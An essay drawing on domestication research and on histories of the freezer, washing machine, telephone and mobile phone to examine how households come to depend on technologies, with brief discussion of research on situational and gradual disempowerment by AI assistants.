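# How household technologies become indispensable, and what this implies for gradual dependence on AI

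## How researchers study a technology's entry into the home

People came to need a home internet connection without ever deciding to, and it would be hard to say exactly when it stopped being an extra. Peil and Röser's *Conceptualizing Re-Domestication* (2023) reports on 25 German couples whom researchers visited several times between 2008 and 2016. At the first visit, most couples went online at a computer in a separate room, often a study, sometimes a basement or a niche in the hallway. That suited people who looked something up a few times a week. Over the following years, some couples argued about time spent apart at the screen. By 2016, most used small portable devices to go online around the house, and couples were using the internet in bedrooms, in bathrooms and on balconies.

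Freezers, telephones and mobile phones all entered homes as optional purchases and became indispensable to many households, meaning that ordinary life without them no longer works as other people expect it to. AI assistants may now be following the same path. The researchers who have looked most closely at how this change happens study "domestication", the process by which people bring a technology into daily life, give it a place, build routines around it and attach meaning to it. The term comes from the taming of wild animals.

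### Origins in Britain and Norway

The most cited early statement of the idea is a 1992 chapter by Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley in the collection *Consuming Technologies*. They borrowed the anthropologist Igor Kopytoff's notion that a thing has a biography, so a researcher can follow a television set through its life in a household.

Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, traces the chapter to several strands of work in the 1980s. Scholars of television had studied programmes mainly as texts and done little research on what viewers did in their living rooms. Anthropologists and students of consumption were asking how people choose, arrange and feel about their possessions. Video games and home computers had also begun to compete with television for people's time, and sometimes for the same screen, so it made less sense to study the television set alone.

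The fieldwork began at Brunel University, where Silverstone, Morley and colleagues issued a discussion paper, *Families, technologies and consumption*, in 1989. The team completed 20 case studies of nuclear families. Little of this material was published, although the theory based on it is much cited, and Haddon remarks that many later commentators seem to know only the one family that Hirsch wrote up. Haddon and Silverstone continued the work at Sussex University, spending a year on each of three groups: teleworkers, lone parents and the "young elderly", people aged 60 to 75.

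Norwegian researchers in Trondheim were developing the idea of domestication at the same time. They came from technology studies, and Haddon (2016), in *Domestication analysis and a case study of children's experience of smartphones*, explains that they connected domestication to research on why technologies take the form they do. They wanted to know how people continued to shape a technology once they had started using it. Some of them also studied domestication beyond the household. Knut Sørensen, for instance, wrote about how Norway as a society domesticated the car. The larger scale matters because a family can hardly decide by itself whether it needs a car.

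### Long conversations

Domestication researchers work slowly and with few households. In the first British studies, they observed families at home, interviewed them and asked them to keep time diaries. Later they added several exercises, which Haddon (2006) lists in *The contribution of domestication research to in-home computing and media consumption*. Family members drew mental maps of their home and diagrams of their social networks, talked through the photograph album, listed their devices and went over the family budget.

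In the Sussex project, the interviewer normally saw each household twice, with partners sometimes together and sometimes apart, after they had kept a diary of their activities for a week. The researchers called these interviews "long conversations" and repeated them because people misremember and like to present themselves well. In Haddon (1998), *Methodological considerations in the UK*, a few teleworkers claimed to manage well at home, but their partners then described the crises they regularly faced. In another study, parents gave the same account of their television rules, but their children contradicted it. Haddon checked such accounts against the diary and asked people to describe a particular event, such as their last major purchase, as well as what they normally did.

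These interviews also showed why it is hard to date the moment a device became necessary. People often had only a vague memory of why they had bought things long ago, though they remembered better when the purchase had changed their lives, as a first television did. Partners sometimes disagreed, with one saying that they had needed the new technology and the other calling that need a justification made up afterwards. A questionnaire that asks people when and why they came to need something will collect many such reconstructions.

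Some participants dropped out because of the diary, and others took weeks to fill it in. When a cable television company paid for a faster study, the researchers gave up both the diary and the second interview. A few dozen households also cannot show how common a pattern is. Haddon accepts this and says that domestication researchers generally do not try to prove social trends. After he found in interviews that people devised ways to control their telephone calls, he added questions about it to a survey of five European countries to see how common this was.

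### Four processes, seen through one device

The 1992 chapter distinguishes four processes. The home internet connection will serve to show what a fieldworker would look for in each.

*Appropriation* is the part of domestication in which people acquire a technology and make it their own. A fieldworker who arrives early enough hears a couple discuss whether to get a connection, what they imagine doing with it and whether they can afford it. Later researchers have to rely on people's memories, as the German team did when it asked couples in 2008 how they had first gone online. Silverstone and Haddon (1996), in *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, stress that appropriation involves more than buying. Morley (1992), in *Television audiences and cultural studies*, argues, for example, that parents bought home computers in the 1980s partly as a token of the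 future, a blessing on their children. Many then didn't know how to make them work, and the computers went back in their boxes under the stairs.

*Objectification* is the part in which the technology gets a visible place in the home or on a screen. Fieldworkers can study it by drawing a floor plan. The German couples who kept the internet in a separate room did so largely because they associated computers with work and wanted them away from the places where they relaxed. Wireless networking had been available since 2002 and some households owned laptops, but they mostly left the laptop in one spot like a desktop computer. Fieldworkers can therefore use a floor plan to learn what people think a device is for, as well as where the cable reaches. They can also use it to learn how family members monitor each other. British parents, for example, put computers, televisions and phones in shared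 rooms so that they could monitor their children.

*Incorporation* is the part in which people build the technology into their routines and timetables. Time diaries are well suited to studying it because they show when people went online, for how long, and what activities this displaced. Among couples in Germany, the trouble started when one partner, usually the man, began to spend far more time online than the other, and the couple lost time they would have spent watching television together. Later, many couples combined the two by going online while the television was on.

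*Conversion* is the part in which people show their use of a technology to others outside the household, who may come to expect it. The fieldworker listens for what people tell visitors and notices what they leave on view. Some British teleworkers kept their high-tech equipment where visitors would see it, as proof that they were working and not unemployed. Some households, mainly middle-class ones, resisted large televisions and satellite dishes because of what outsiders would think: "They'd think we're the type of people who watch TV all day!"

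In its older sense, conversion means displaying a technology to people outside the household. With a communication technology, display easily turns into an expectation that people will have it. Haddon (2011) points out in *Domestication analysis, objects of study, and the centrality of technologies* that a channel becomes more attractive once enough of a person's friends use it, and that people without internet access face a real barrier when they can only apply for something online. The household's own view of whether it needs a connection then matters less.

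### The moral economy of the household

Many of the German couples felt that sitting in separate rooms, each with a screen, took something away from their life as a couple, so they tried putting the computer beside the television or sharing one room for work and meals. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley called the setting in which people make such choices, guided by values like togetherness, the "moral economy of the household". Goods arrive from the market with a price and with meanings that advertisers and designers have given them. At home, people renegotiate those meanings according to what they think is right about money, time, children and one another.

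Livingstone observes in *The meaning of domestic technologies* that when families talk about the television or the telephone, they are also discussing who lets whom use what and judging each other's activities. This idea is useful for studying dependence because it treats "need" as something household members argue about, and a fieldworker can listen to those arguments.

The phrase makes a household sound more united than it may be. Haddon watched for this in joint interviews, where one partner might insist that the family shared certain values while the other merely went along. Peil and Röser report that some women in the German study had left most online tasks to their male partners, who had partly claimed the internet as their own territory. After a separation or the partner's death, these women had to learn the skills themselves. An inventory of devices would have counted them as members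 of a connected household for years, though during that time they had relied on a person more than on a technology. Later researchers, including Maria Bakardjieva, have debated the concept. In 2005 she and Silverstone also discussed whether researchers should study the household or the home.

### Is it a timetable, and who tames whom?

The four processes were originally described as "non-discrete elements", and Peil and Röser describe an open cycle in which each affects the others, so their order on the list doesn't show how far a technology has got. In the German homes, heavier use (incorporation) unsettled the computer's place in the house (objectification), and the new place encouraged other uses. By 2011 a slight majority of the couples had brought the internet into shared living spaces, and by 2013 most had also taken up mobile use around the home.

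Peil and Röser attribute changes in media habits partly to new devices, but more fundamentally to people's changing needs. They found that upheavals such as a birth or a separation changed habits faster than new equipment did. They use the term re-domestication for a period in which people rework how a technology fits into their home lives. People may also come to use a technology less. One woman in the study, who had gone online reluctantly because her job required it, cut her use drastically when she retired. Some people give up a technology soon after buying it. When Silverstone and Haddon studied four early buyers of CD-i, a multimedia player made by Philips, two had passed it on or abandoned it within six months.

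So acquiring a technology does not predict routine use, and routine use may not last. The scheme therefore serves only as a guide to where to look and what to ask. Haddon accepts that researchers could treat it as something like a checklist, though he prefers to call it a framework.

The metaphor of taming causes a harder problem because it puts the household in charge, whereas someone who worries about dependence suspects that the household has been adjusting to the technology. Haddon concedes in his 2011 article that researchers in this tradition have mostly asked how people manage their devices and have paid less attention to how the devices affect their lives. Bakardjieva had already pressed this point.

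A good but partial reply is that the interviewers who recorded people's rules and strategies also recorded a common feeling of dependency, first on the fixed-line phone and increasingly on the mobile phone and email. Haddon explains that people adjust their behaviour on the assumption that the technology will be available, until they find it difficult to imagine going back. They are then "locked in", as people can be to travelling by car, and it comes as a shock when the line fails. On this account, successful taming and growing dependence can be the same process, because the more routines a household builds around its connection, the more of them fail when the connection does. The reply is partial because it rests largely on what people said they felt. An interview can establish that someone dreads losing the phone, but not what they could still manage without it.

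Manufacturers as well as users help a technology fit into the home. Silverstone and Haddon retell the design historian Adrian Forty's account of early radio. A 1924 receiver displayed its wires, valves and controls. Once radio had become a mass-market product, manufacturers hid the workings in a wooden cabinet that matched the furniture. Silverstone and Haddon call this an attempt at pre-domestication, meaning that designers anticipate the object's place in the home. They add that consumers largely do not see the constraints that design and marketing place on them.

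### Use, habit, dependence and disempowerment

It is easy to confuse use with habit. Haddon interviewed people who used the internet only now and then, to check opening times or travel details before a trip. Use becomes a habit when it recurs without a fresh decision, as when a couple reach for the tablet every evening once the television is on.

People depend on a technology when going without it would be hard because alternatives, skills or arrangements have lapsed. How often they use it is a poor guide to whether they depend on it. A family that watches television every night may lose little beyond entertainment when the set breaks. Someone who goes online only twice a year, to file a form that an office no longer accepts on paper, still depends on the internet for that purpose. Haddon makes the related point that how central a technology is to people's lives is by no means identical to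 their dependence on it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define situational disempowerment for their analysis of conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions don't align with those values. The paper defines values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences.

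Sharma and colleagues illustrate the boundary with navigation. Suppose someone loses the ability to find their position by the stars but gains access to GPS. Their behaviour has changed and they have lost a skill, but under this definition they are no less empowered, because they still know where they are and can still go where they want. Losing a skill is disempowering only when the skill was integral to perceiving the world accurately, sensing what matters to oneself or acting on it.

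The navigator may still be dependent on GPS. If the signal fails and nobody aboard can use a sextant, the lapsed skill matters, but the definition does not count that exposure while GPS is working. A person can also be disempowered without being dependent. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who values a local forest, is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment does not reflect their actual position, they have been disempowered in that instance, even though they could have written their own and still could.

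Celestial navigation is also an easy example, because GPS does the same job and few people's values involve navigating by the stars. The case is less clear for someone who no longer judges the reliability of a source, or no longer finds their own words for a difficult letter. Both skills plausibly fall under the exception, but deciding would require knowing what the person values. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that chat transcripts often do not show this. Researchers designed the long household interview to find it out, by asking people about their priorities and getting a second opinion from a partner.

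A larger hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people across whole societies could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation in them. Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the hypothesis in 2025, argue that as these systems rely less on people, people become less able to keep them aligned with human values. Sharma and colleagues describe this as more permanent and structural than situational disempowerment, since it would narrow the range of actions through which people could express their values.

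## The freezer and the washing machine

Around 1969, about 3% of people in Britain owned a freezer. By 1995 more than 96% of households had one, and according to *Configuring domestic technologies* (Pantzar, Shove and colleagues, 1999), no other kitchen appliance had spread as fast. In *Defrosting the freezer* (2000), Elizabeth Shove and Dale Southerton found that the main reason for owning a freezer changed twice as freezers spread. People bought them in 1969 for quite different reasons from those that later made them hard to give up.

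The researchers read fourteen freezer cookery books published between 1968 and 1996, interviewed retailers and the owners of a kitchen company, and visited shops, sometimes posing as customers. They also drew on 35 interviews about how suburban households organised themselves. The cookery books are better evidence of what people were told a freezer was for than of how they used it.

### From runner beans to ready meals

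The first people to buy freezers grew fruit and vegetables or baked in quantity, so they had too much food at once. The freezer, which usually stood in the garage, let them eat summer fruit in winter. Households without a garden had little reason to want a freezer.

That changed in the 1970s. A switch from absorption to compression technology made freezers much cheaper to buy, and most new fridges had a small frozen compartment, so people who had never thought of buying a freezer learned to use frozen food. Supermarkets expanded and began to sell it reliably. A family could now fill a chest freezer by buying in bulk and cooking in batches, and the cookery books recommended this as efficient housekeeping. Kemp (1973), in *The Home Freezer Comes into Its Own*, a report for the retail trade, expected 11% of homes to have a freezer by the end of that year. About a third had one by the middle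 of the decade and over half by 1980. (These figures come from different counts, so the exact speed of the rise is uncertain.)

Meanwhile, builders and manufacturers were redesigning kitchens as fitted kitchens, with standard spaces under the worktop for appliances. By the end of the 1970s, manufacturers were making freezers to fit these spaces. The freezer moved indoors, a clear example of what domestication researchers call objectification. Makers sold the microwave as an oven, but Pantzar and colleagues argue that it caught on in the early 1980s because it thawed food quickly, which removed the freezer's main drawback.

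From the 1980s, freezers were sold on convenience. Shops charged about £100 extra for frost-free models, which used more energy but never needed defrosting. People also seem to have changed what they kept in their freezers, though Shove and Southerton warn that their evidence on this is haphazard. One interviewee remembered the "gigantic" freezers of the seventies, which held a month's shopping, leftovers and home baking, and said that people now mostly filled theirs with packet meals, bread, milk, peas and pizza. Householders themselves talked about timing, and the researchers call freezers in this role "time machines". One householder explained that with food in the freezer, it didn't matter so much if nobody could get to the shop.

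No household in this history ever had to decide whether its weekly meals should rely on a freezer. A couple in 1970 was deciding what to do with a glut of beans, and by 1990 a couple was furnishing a kitchen that already had a space for the freezer and shopping at a supermarket with aisles of frozen food. Pantzar and colleagues describe a loop in which people use freezers to cope with a crowded timetable that is crowded partly because appliances have let them schedule work and shopping differently. Owning a freezer also creates small obligations, because the owner has to keep it stocked, which means going to a suitable shop and getting home before the food thaws.

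Still, the researchers show more clearly that shops and kitchens changed than that people could no longer manage without a freezer. The householders they quote valued having a reserve and being spared a trip, but "one less thing to worry about" does not imply that ordinary life would stop without one.

The comparison with Finland and Norway also qualifies the idea that nobody decides to make a technology indispensable, because organisations there set out to make freezers normal, even if no household decided to become dependent on one. In 1957, interviewers visited 532 Finnish farming households and found a single freezer, and 81% of the households still salted their meat. But Finland's Work Efficiency Association was already publishing articles in favour of freezing, and it advised buyers to choose a large model because families elsewhere had found theirs too small within a year. Norwegian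 institutes had published research on freezing vegetables. Freezers became normal earlier and faster in Scandinavia than in Britain, where promotion was left to business, and the researchers attribute this largely to the work of such organisations.

For *Condensing practices*, Hand and Shove (2007) interviewed people from 40 British households, some two decades after freezers had apparently become a settled part of the home. They found that people used their freezers in varied and unstable ways. They object to the word "domestication" because they think it misses how much an object's role in daily life keeps changing. The objection is weaker against the open cycle that Peil and Röser describe, but it does count against any attempt to name the year Britain came to need the freezer.

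### The washing that came back home

A washing machine does much the same job as it did in the 1920s, but people wash far more with it. The American historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan made this point in *More Work for Mother* (1983), where she argued more broadly that household appliances mostly replaced work that men, children and servants had done, while married women went on working about as long as before and to higher standards.

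Cowan restated the case in *Less Work For Mother?*, an essay for the magazine Invention & Technology that describes how American families did their washing before they had a machine. Many paid a laundress, including some very poor households in which the wife was disabled or worked full time in a field or factory. Others sent their washing to large mechanised commercial laundries, which had existed since the 1860s and were in virtually every urban neighbourhood by the 1920s. Just over a quarter of families in Zanesville, Ohio, had an electric washer in 1926, and by 1941, 52% of American households either owned one or could use one in their building.

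The washing machine looked like a bargain to many families because they compared a single payment with years of laundry bills and counted the housewife's time as free. Laundresses and laundries lost their customers. *This Day in Labor History* (2013), a series on the history and politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes Cowan's remark that laundry was one of the few household jobs that seemed to be leaving the home, but it then returned.

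The laundries could close without any family wanting them to. Once enough families stopped using them, the neighbours who still sent their sheets out had to find another way to wash them. Cowan gives fuller evidence of this process for the car. As more housewives learned to drive, grocers, butchers and bakers stopped delivering, particularly during the Depression, and doctors found they earned more when patients came to them. One time-use expert estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. By then, a family that chose not to own a car could no longer have the grocer deliver.

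The other half of the argument is that standards of cleanliness rose. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to go in the wash. Housewives who had put one fresh sheet on the bed each week, moving the top sheet to the bottom, began changing both. Teenagers changed their underwear daily instead of at weekends. After no-iron fabrics appeared in the early 1960s, families also began washing many clothes at home instead of sending them to the cleaner. Cowan estimates that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. Time spent on laundry rose slightly, from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964.

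Cowan (1976), in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, concluded that household standards had probably risen, but that this could not be proved because people thought such changes too trivial to write down. She relied heavily on articles and advertisements in women's magazines. She also left open whether the new machines had driven out servants or the shortage of servants had created demand for machines. Her figures suggest that the servants went first, since the number of paid servants per 1,000 Americans fell from 98.9 in 1900 to 58.0 in 1920, and mass production of electric washers only began in the 1920s.

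The economic historian Joel Mokyr accepts that housework fell less than one would expect, and may have increased for long periods, but he gives a different reason. In *Why "More Work for Mother?"* (2000), he argues that as scientists learned how infectious diseases spread, women became persuaded that their family's health depended on how much housework they did. On this view, mothers would have wanted cleaner sheets even without washing machines. The two explanations fit together fairly well, though, since a washing machine makes it easier to act on that belief.

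*Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion?* (Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf, 2025) finds signs of the same thing in research on robot vacuum cleaners and other automated household devices. Some studies report that people raise their standards of cleanliness and comfort after buying these devices. Robot vacuums also create a new chore, because owners have to tidy the floor so that the robot doesn't get stuck. The review also cites households in which a new device led people to share chores differently.

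### Did the machines save time?

A machine almost certainly saves time on a given pile of washing. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) describes a 1945–46 study of 12 American farm wives. Washing a 38-pound load by hand took about 4 hours and ironing it another 4.5. With electric appliances, the washing took 41 minutes and the ironing 1.75 hours. These figures are consistent with Cowan's claim that the amount of laundry grew. At these rates, a household could have washed and ironed about three and a half times as much in the same time.

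Researchers disagree about how much total housework time fell. Adamopoulou and colleagues report that the average American household spent 58 hours a week on cooking, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and only 18 by 1975. Cowan cites a survey of time studies by JoAnn Vanek, who found that housewives without paid jobs averaged about 53 hours throughout 1920 to 1970. Vanek counted more kinds of work and left out employed women, who did far less housework and whose numbers were growing as more wives took jobs. These differences explain some of the gap, though it is hard to say how much.

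Jonathan Gershuny and John Robinson later concluded that appliances had significantly cut women's routine housework between 1965 and 1985. But neither they nor Vanek had data on which households owned the machines, so they compared earlier years with later ones and assumed that appliances explained the difference. In *Appliances and their impact*, Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) instead used a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both how people spent their time and which appliances they owned. They found that owning appliances was rarely associated with less housework for women, and sometimes with more.

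Gershuny (2004), in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work*, replied that they had mistaken differences between households for changes over time. A family with small children may buy a tumble dryer because it has so much washing, and it would still have more washing than its neighbours afterwards. This objection is serious because a survey taken in one year cannot show what would have happened to the same family without the dryer. The evidence supports Cowan best for full-time housewives up to the 1960s, and less well after that.

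A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1983) complained that Cowan had judged labour by hours alone, and asked whether driving a child to ballet was comparable to beating rugs. But she did agree that the machines had ended much of the drudgery, and thought that nobody who had washed sheets by hand without hot running water would want to go back. For dependence, the amount of laundry matters more than the hours of work. A woman in 1925 whose machine broke down could hire a laundress or spend a hard day at the tub. Her granddaughter had several times as much to wash and fewer people to send it to.

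### Lifelines and luxuries

Around 1990, Livingstone asked husbands and wives in 16 British families about their appliances, interviewing each partner alone for about 45 minutes. She had them sort the appliances into groups, pick the odd one out of three, and explain their choices. Women talked about necessity more than men did. One, whom she calls Shirley Lyon, put the washing machine first among her "lifelines", followed by the tumble drier, the telephone and the stereo. Another, Lynn Irving, said she couldn't live without her washing machine or her freezer, and that the washing machine has "got to be used whether I like it or not."

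She also said that clothes must be changed every day and that the washing "cannot wait". Cowan had to infer rising standards from magazines, but this woman stated one as a fact, without suggesting that earlier generations might have found it odd. Livingstone noticed that men and women often spoke as if nobody had chosen to switch anything on, saying that televisions "go on" and washing machines "have to" be used.

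Partners sometimes disagreed about what was necessary. Linda Bell wanted a washing machine, but her husband said they didn't really need one. She thought launderettes ruined clothes, so she washed by hand. In the Simon family, the wife got up at six to finish the washing and ironing before anyone else was awake. Livingstone found that men often had nothing to say about the washing machine, so a survey that questioned the "head of the household" might have missed the person who relied on it most.

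Shirley Lyon's lifelines include a stereo, though she presumably would have survived without it. Linda Bell badly wanted a washing machine but did not depend on one, since she washed by hand.

### What an observer could have counted

When Kemp wrote in 1973, about nine British homes in ten had no freezer. Yet specialist freezer centres were already selling more than £20 million of frozen food, and supermarkets were responding. Kemp expected people to shop less often and thought that large stores would probably open away from town centres. *The Demand for Food in the United Kingdom* (Davis, 1983) records dramatic growth in frozen vegetable sales in the early 1970s. Someone measuring frozen-food shelves could therefore have seen shops reorganising while few homes had a freezer. But longer shelves would have been evidence only that frozen food was popular. To find out whether people without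 a freezer were losing out, the observer would also have had to count the small shops within walking distance and check what fresh food they still sold.

For laundry, it was useful to count the businesses that closed. Town directories listed laundries, and the census counted servants. How often people changed their sheets would have been just as informative, but hardly anyone recorded it. Shove made a similar point about energy and water in *Converging Conventions of Comfort, Cleanliness and Convenience* (2003), arguing that much of what people consume is invisible because it depends on their habits and how they use their appliances, as well as on what they buy.

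*Breadline Britain 1983* asked the public which goods and activities were necessities, and most people considered a wide range of them necessary. Nearly 3.5 million people lacked things like carpets, a washing machine or a fridge because they could not afford them. National averages hid such differences. According to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1995), 75% of pensioner households had a freezer in 1991–92, up from 32% in 1979, but only 62% of pensioners living alone had one.

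Ownership figures become less useful as they approach 100%. In Britain, 54% of people had a washing machine at home in 1972–73, 79% ten years later and 89% in 1992–93, according to Radical Statistics. The UK Housing Review puts the share of households with one at 97% by 2017. Its 2026 edition, from the Chartered Institute of Housing, has no current figure because the official survey no longer collects it.

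## The telephone: a slow spread, a fire and communities that refused

American farm families gave up telephones in large numbers between the world wars. USDA's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States* shows that 38.7% of farms had one in 1920, 34.0% in 1930 and 25.0% in 1940. British ownership of freezers and washing machines did not fall like this, so the telephone is a better test of whether households can give up a technology they have adopted.

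The sociologist Claude Fischer wrote the best-known history of the American telephone, *America Calling* (1992), which covers the years up to 1940. In an earlier article, *Technology's Retreat* (1987), he reported that at least a third of the farm homes that once had a telephone had disconnected it.

### A convenience that farmers gave up

The telephone spread slowly after Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876. According to a University of Houston radio series on the history of engineering, one American in a thousand owned a telephone by 1880, and only about one in 70 did in the late 1890s. By 1929, 42% of households had one.

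Commentators expected far more of the telephone than these numbers suggest. The journalist Graham Rayman lists early fears that people would stop writing letters and visiting friends, and a hope, in an 1881 issue of Scientific American, for a "kinship of humanity". Fischer thought nobody could prove that any of this had happened. Rayman quotes him as saying that the telephone "did not radically alter American ways of life", and that Americans used it to pursue their existing ways of life more vigorously. Much of Fischer's local evidence came from three towns in northern California, so his conclusion may not hold equally well everywhere.

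In Rayman's interpretation, the telephone turned out to be more like the washing machine than like fire. Given Cowan's account of the washing machine, this is less reassuring than it sounds, because people can keep their way of life and still come to rely on a new device to maintain it.

The timing suggests that the Depression was only part of the reason so many farmers gave up their telephones. According to USDA figures, about 359,000 fewer farms had telephones in 1930 than in 1920, and a further 612,000 fewer had them by 1940. More than a third of the loss had come by 1930, when the Depression had barely begun. The farms themselves had not disappeared, since their number fell by only about 5% over the twenty years.

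Poor service was part of the reason. Indiana Public Media describes farmers in the 1910s and 1920s organising their own small companies and cutting their own poles. Some lines connected only two houses. Two-thirds of Indiana farmhouses had a telephone in 1920, but only 45% did in 1940. According to a University of Michigan case study, much of the rural equipment from before the First World War was deteriorating by the 1930s. A farmer who had put up a line cheaply might have faced a much larger bill to rebuild it.

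Fischer attributed the decline to worsening service, the car, and low farm incomes, which had begun well before 1929. A family with a car could drive to town or to a neighbour's, so when money was short, many kept the car and gave up the telephone. The car had partly replaced the telephone, and Cowan's account of grocers who stopped delivering once enough customers could drive suggests that households could then come to depend on the car.

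The farm figures show that adoption can reverse on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that dependence can. In 1920 about six farms in ten had no telephone, so country doctors, shopkeepers and neighbours must still have been used to dealing with people they couldn't ring. That probably made giving up the telephone bearable. The figures also don't distinguish families that decided the telephone wasn't worth the money from those that had little choice, because they could no longer pay or their line had stopped working.

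Each household that left a shared line may also have made its neighbours more likely to leave, though the census cannot show this. Those who remained had one fewer household to call and fewer people to share the cost of repairs.

The share of farms with a telephone then recovered to 31.8% in 1945 and 38.2% in 1950, roughly where it had been thirty years earlier, and rose to 65.0% in 1959. In 1940, the poor quality of the lines was a reason to doubt that farmers had tried the telephone and rejected it, though an observer who looked only at the decline could easily have concluded that they had.

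### Three weeks without a line

A large part of lower Manhattan lost its telephones in a single night, rather than over two decades as farm families had. Just after midnight on 27 February 1975, a fire started in the cable vault beneath a New York Telephone building at Second Avenue and 13th Street. The maintenance man on duty tried to ring the fire department, but the building's own lines were already failing, so he had to use a call box in the street.

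Among the sources used here, the fullest account of the fire comes from John Brooks's history *Telephone*, as reproduced in a post to a network engineers' mailing list, NANOG's *Some History on Telco Fires* (2001). The fire cut off 300 city blocks, with 104,000 lines serving 170,000 telephones. Six hospitals and medical centres, eleven firehouses, a police precinct and nine public schools were among the places without a working telephone.

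The company restored emergency service to the medical, police and fire facilities within a day, but ordinary subscribers waited until just before midnight on 21 March, 22 days after the fire. Brooks thought the repair would normally have taken a year or more. About 4,000 people worked on it around the clock, some of them cleaning relays with toothbrushes. The company was also lucky that the third floor was vacant, which left room for new equipment, and that the manufacturer had a suitable main frame (the large rack where incoming lines meet the switches) ready to ship to another office. Spare capacity at other exchanges could carry 28,000 of the 104,000 lines, and engineers restarted an old, recently retired switch.

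While the lines were down, the company put 400 mobile pay phones at 32 locations and opened a message centre that delivered 8,000 messages a week, according to BellTel Retirees, an association of former telephone workers. That was only about one message a week for every thirteen dead lines. Volunteers also visited elderly and infirm people who could not leave their homes. This account gives the company's side, with some pride, and covers what the company offered more fully than how residents coped.

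Alan Wurtzel and Colin Turner surveyed residents about those weeks and published the results in 1977 in a collection called *The Social Impact of the Telephone*. Their survey was an early deprivation study, meaning research on what people do and miss when they lose a technology, by accident or by design. Researchers have since run experiments in which people go without AI. A great advantage of studying an accident is that it includes people who would never have volunteered to give up the telephone.

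Residents most missed talking to friends and family, and many said they had felt isolated or uneasy. Some visited people more often. Television, radio and newspapers did little to replace these conversations, presumably because people wanted to hear from someone in particular. But many also found life less hectic and liked knowing that nobody could interrupt them by ringing.

Wurtzel and Turner relied on what people remembered and were willing to report. The outage was also mild in some respects. Residents could use a pay phone or walk a few blocks to where the telephones worked, and they knew the company was repairing the lines. Their friends had probably read about the fire, so residents didn't have to explain why they weren't answering. Someone who is the only person without a telephone does have to explain, and this difference becomes important with mobile phones.

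In other respects the outage was harsher than giving up a telephone would normally be. A family that plans to disconnect can tell its relatives and arrange another way to reach a doctor. The New Yorkers had no time to prepare, so some of their hardship came from the suddenness. Three weeks was also too short for shops, employers and relatives to rebuild the arrangements people had used before telephones were common. A deprivation study like this measures what people can manage with the alternatives that remain, which is close to what dependence means, but it can't measure how well they would live without the technology once everyone had adjusted.

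The fire also exposed a weakness that households could not have seen. The building held twelve exchanges and five machines for switching long-distance calls, and Brooks asked whether it had been prudent to put so much in one place in "the most telephone-dependent area in the country". Residents had chosen to have a telephone but had no say in how much equipment was concentrated in one building. Anyone assessing their dependence before the fire would have had to inspect the exchange as well as interview subscribers.

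### A telephone at the end of the lane

The Old Order Amish, a Christian community known for travelling by horse and buggy, made a rule about the telephone before most of them had one. Diane Zimmerman Umble describes this in *Holding the Line* (1996), a study of the Amish and the related Old Order Mennonites in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania.

Some Amish families got telephones in the early twentieth century. Several households usually shared a line, so neighbours could listen in. In one account passed down in the community, two women gossiped about a third who was on the line, and the quarrel ended up before the church. Leaders also worried about a wire connecting the home to the outside world, and about people phoning each other instead of visiting. Around 1910 the church ruled against telephones in the home.

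The Amish later allowed shared telephones, after families pointed out that they needed some way to call a doctor. Several households could use one telephone in a small shed, often at the end of a lane or beside a field. People had to walk there to make a call, and the ringing could not interrupt a meal. In the terms of domestication research, the Amish settled the question largely through objectification, by keeping the telephone out of the house while still allowing much of its usefulness.

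The Old Order Mennonites were more willing to tolerate telephones in members' homes, but expected their ministers to do without them. Two neighbouring communities with similar beliefs thus made different rules for the same device, which makes it hard to argue that either the technology or the religion determined the result.

Each Amish congregation lives by an agreed set of rules, the *Ordnung*, which members review before communion, normally twice a year. When a new technology appears, leaders may let a few people use it for a time while others watch how it affects family and community life. They ask whether the device will strengthen or weaken the community. Jameson Wetmore, who has written about Amish technology, stresses that the Amish do not consider technology evil in itself. He also argues that the rules help hold the community together by setting its members apart from their neighbours.

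This procedure gave the Amish several things that the New Yorkers and most farm families lacked. They had a date on which the question would come up and people with authority to answer it. They could also watch the telephone in use before many households had built their lives around it. Even ten years after the ruling, fewer than four in ten American farms had a telephone, so refusing one didn't yet cut a family off from much. And because the rule covered everyone, an Amish family's relatives and friends didn't expect to ring them at home, which a single household could not have arranged for itself.

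Refusing the telephone had serious consequences. The telephone was one of the issues in a split around the same time, when a group of families left to form a less strict church. Those who stayed accepted that calling for help would take longer and that those who ran businesses might miss customers. Many also used the telephones of non-Amish neighbours, so the community limited its use of the telephone network rather than giving it up entirely.

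The community made its decision deliberately, but not every member chose freely. Only men serve as ministers, and a baptised member who breaks the rules and won't repent can be shunned. A woman on an isolated farm who badly wanted a telephone therefore had to persuade the others, go without or risk losing her place among them. Few outsiders would accept those terms, though a school or a group of families might borrow the trial period and the fixed review date.

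The rule was also easier to keep because visitors could see a telephone on a kitchen wall and the wire leading to it. The Amish have had more trouble with mobile phones because a person can carry one in a pocket.

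## The mobile phone: when other people expect you to have one

In the New York outage of 1975, whole neighbourhoods lost their telephones together, but someone without a mobile phone today is usually the exception. Friends, employers and banks may need to make separate arrangements for them. A couple can decide between themselves whether they need a freezer, but much of their need for a mobile phone comes from people outside the household.

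### Four conditions

In *Taken for grantedness*, the sociologist Rich Ling (2012) compares the mobile phone with the clock and the car, and describes what has to happen for such a technology to become embedded in society. A critical mass of people must use it, enough to make it useful for dealing with others. They must share reasons for seeing its use as legitimate. Other arrangements must change to suit it, and people must come to expect one another to use it.

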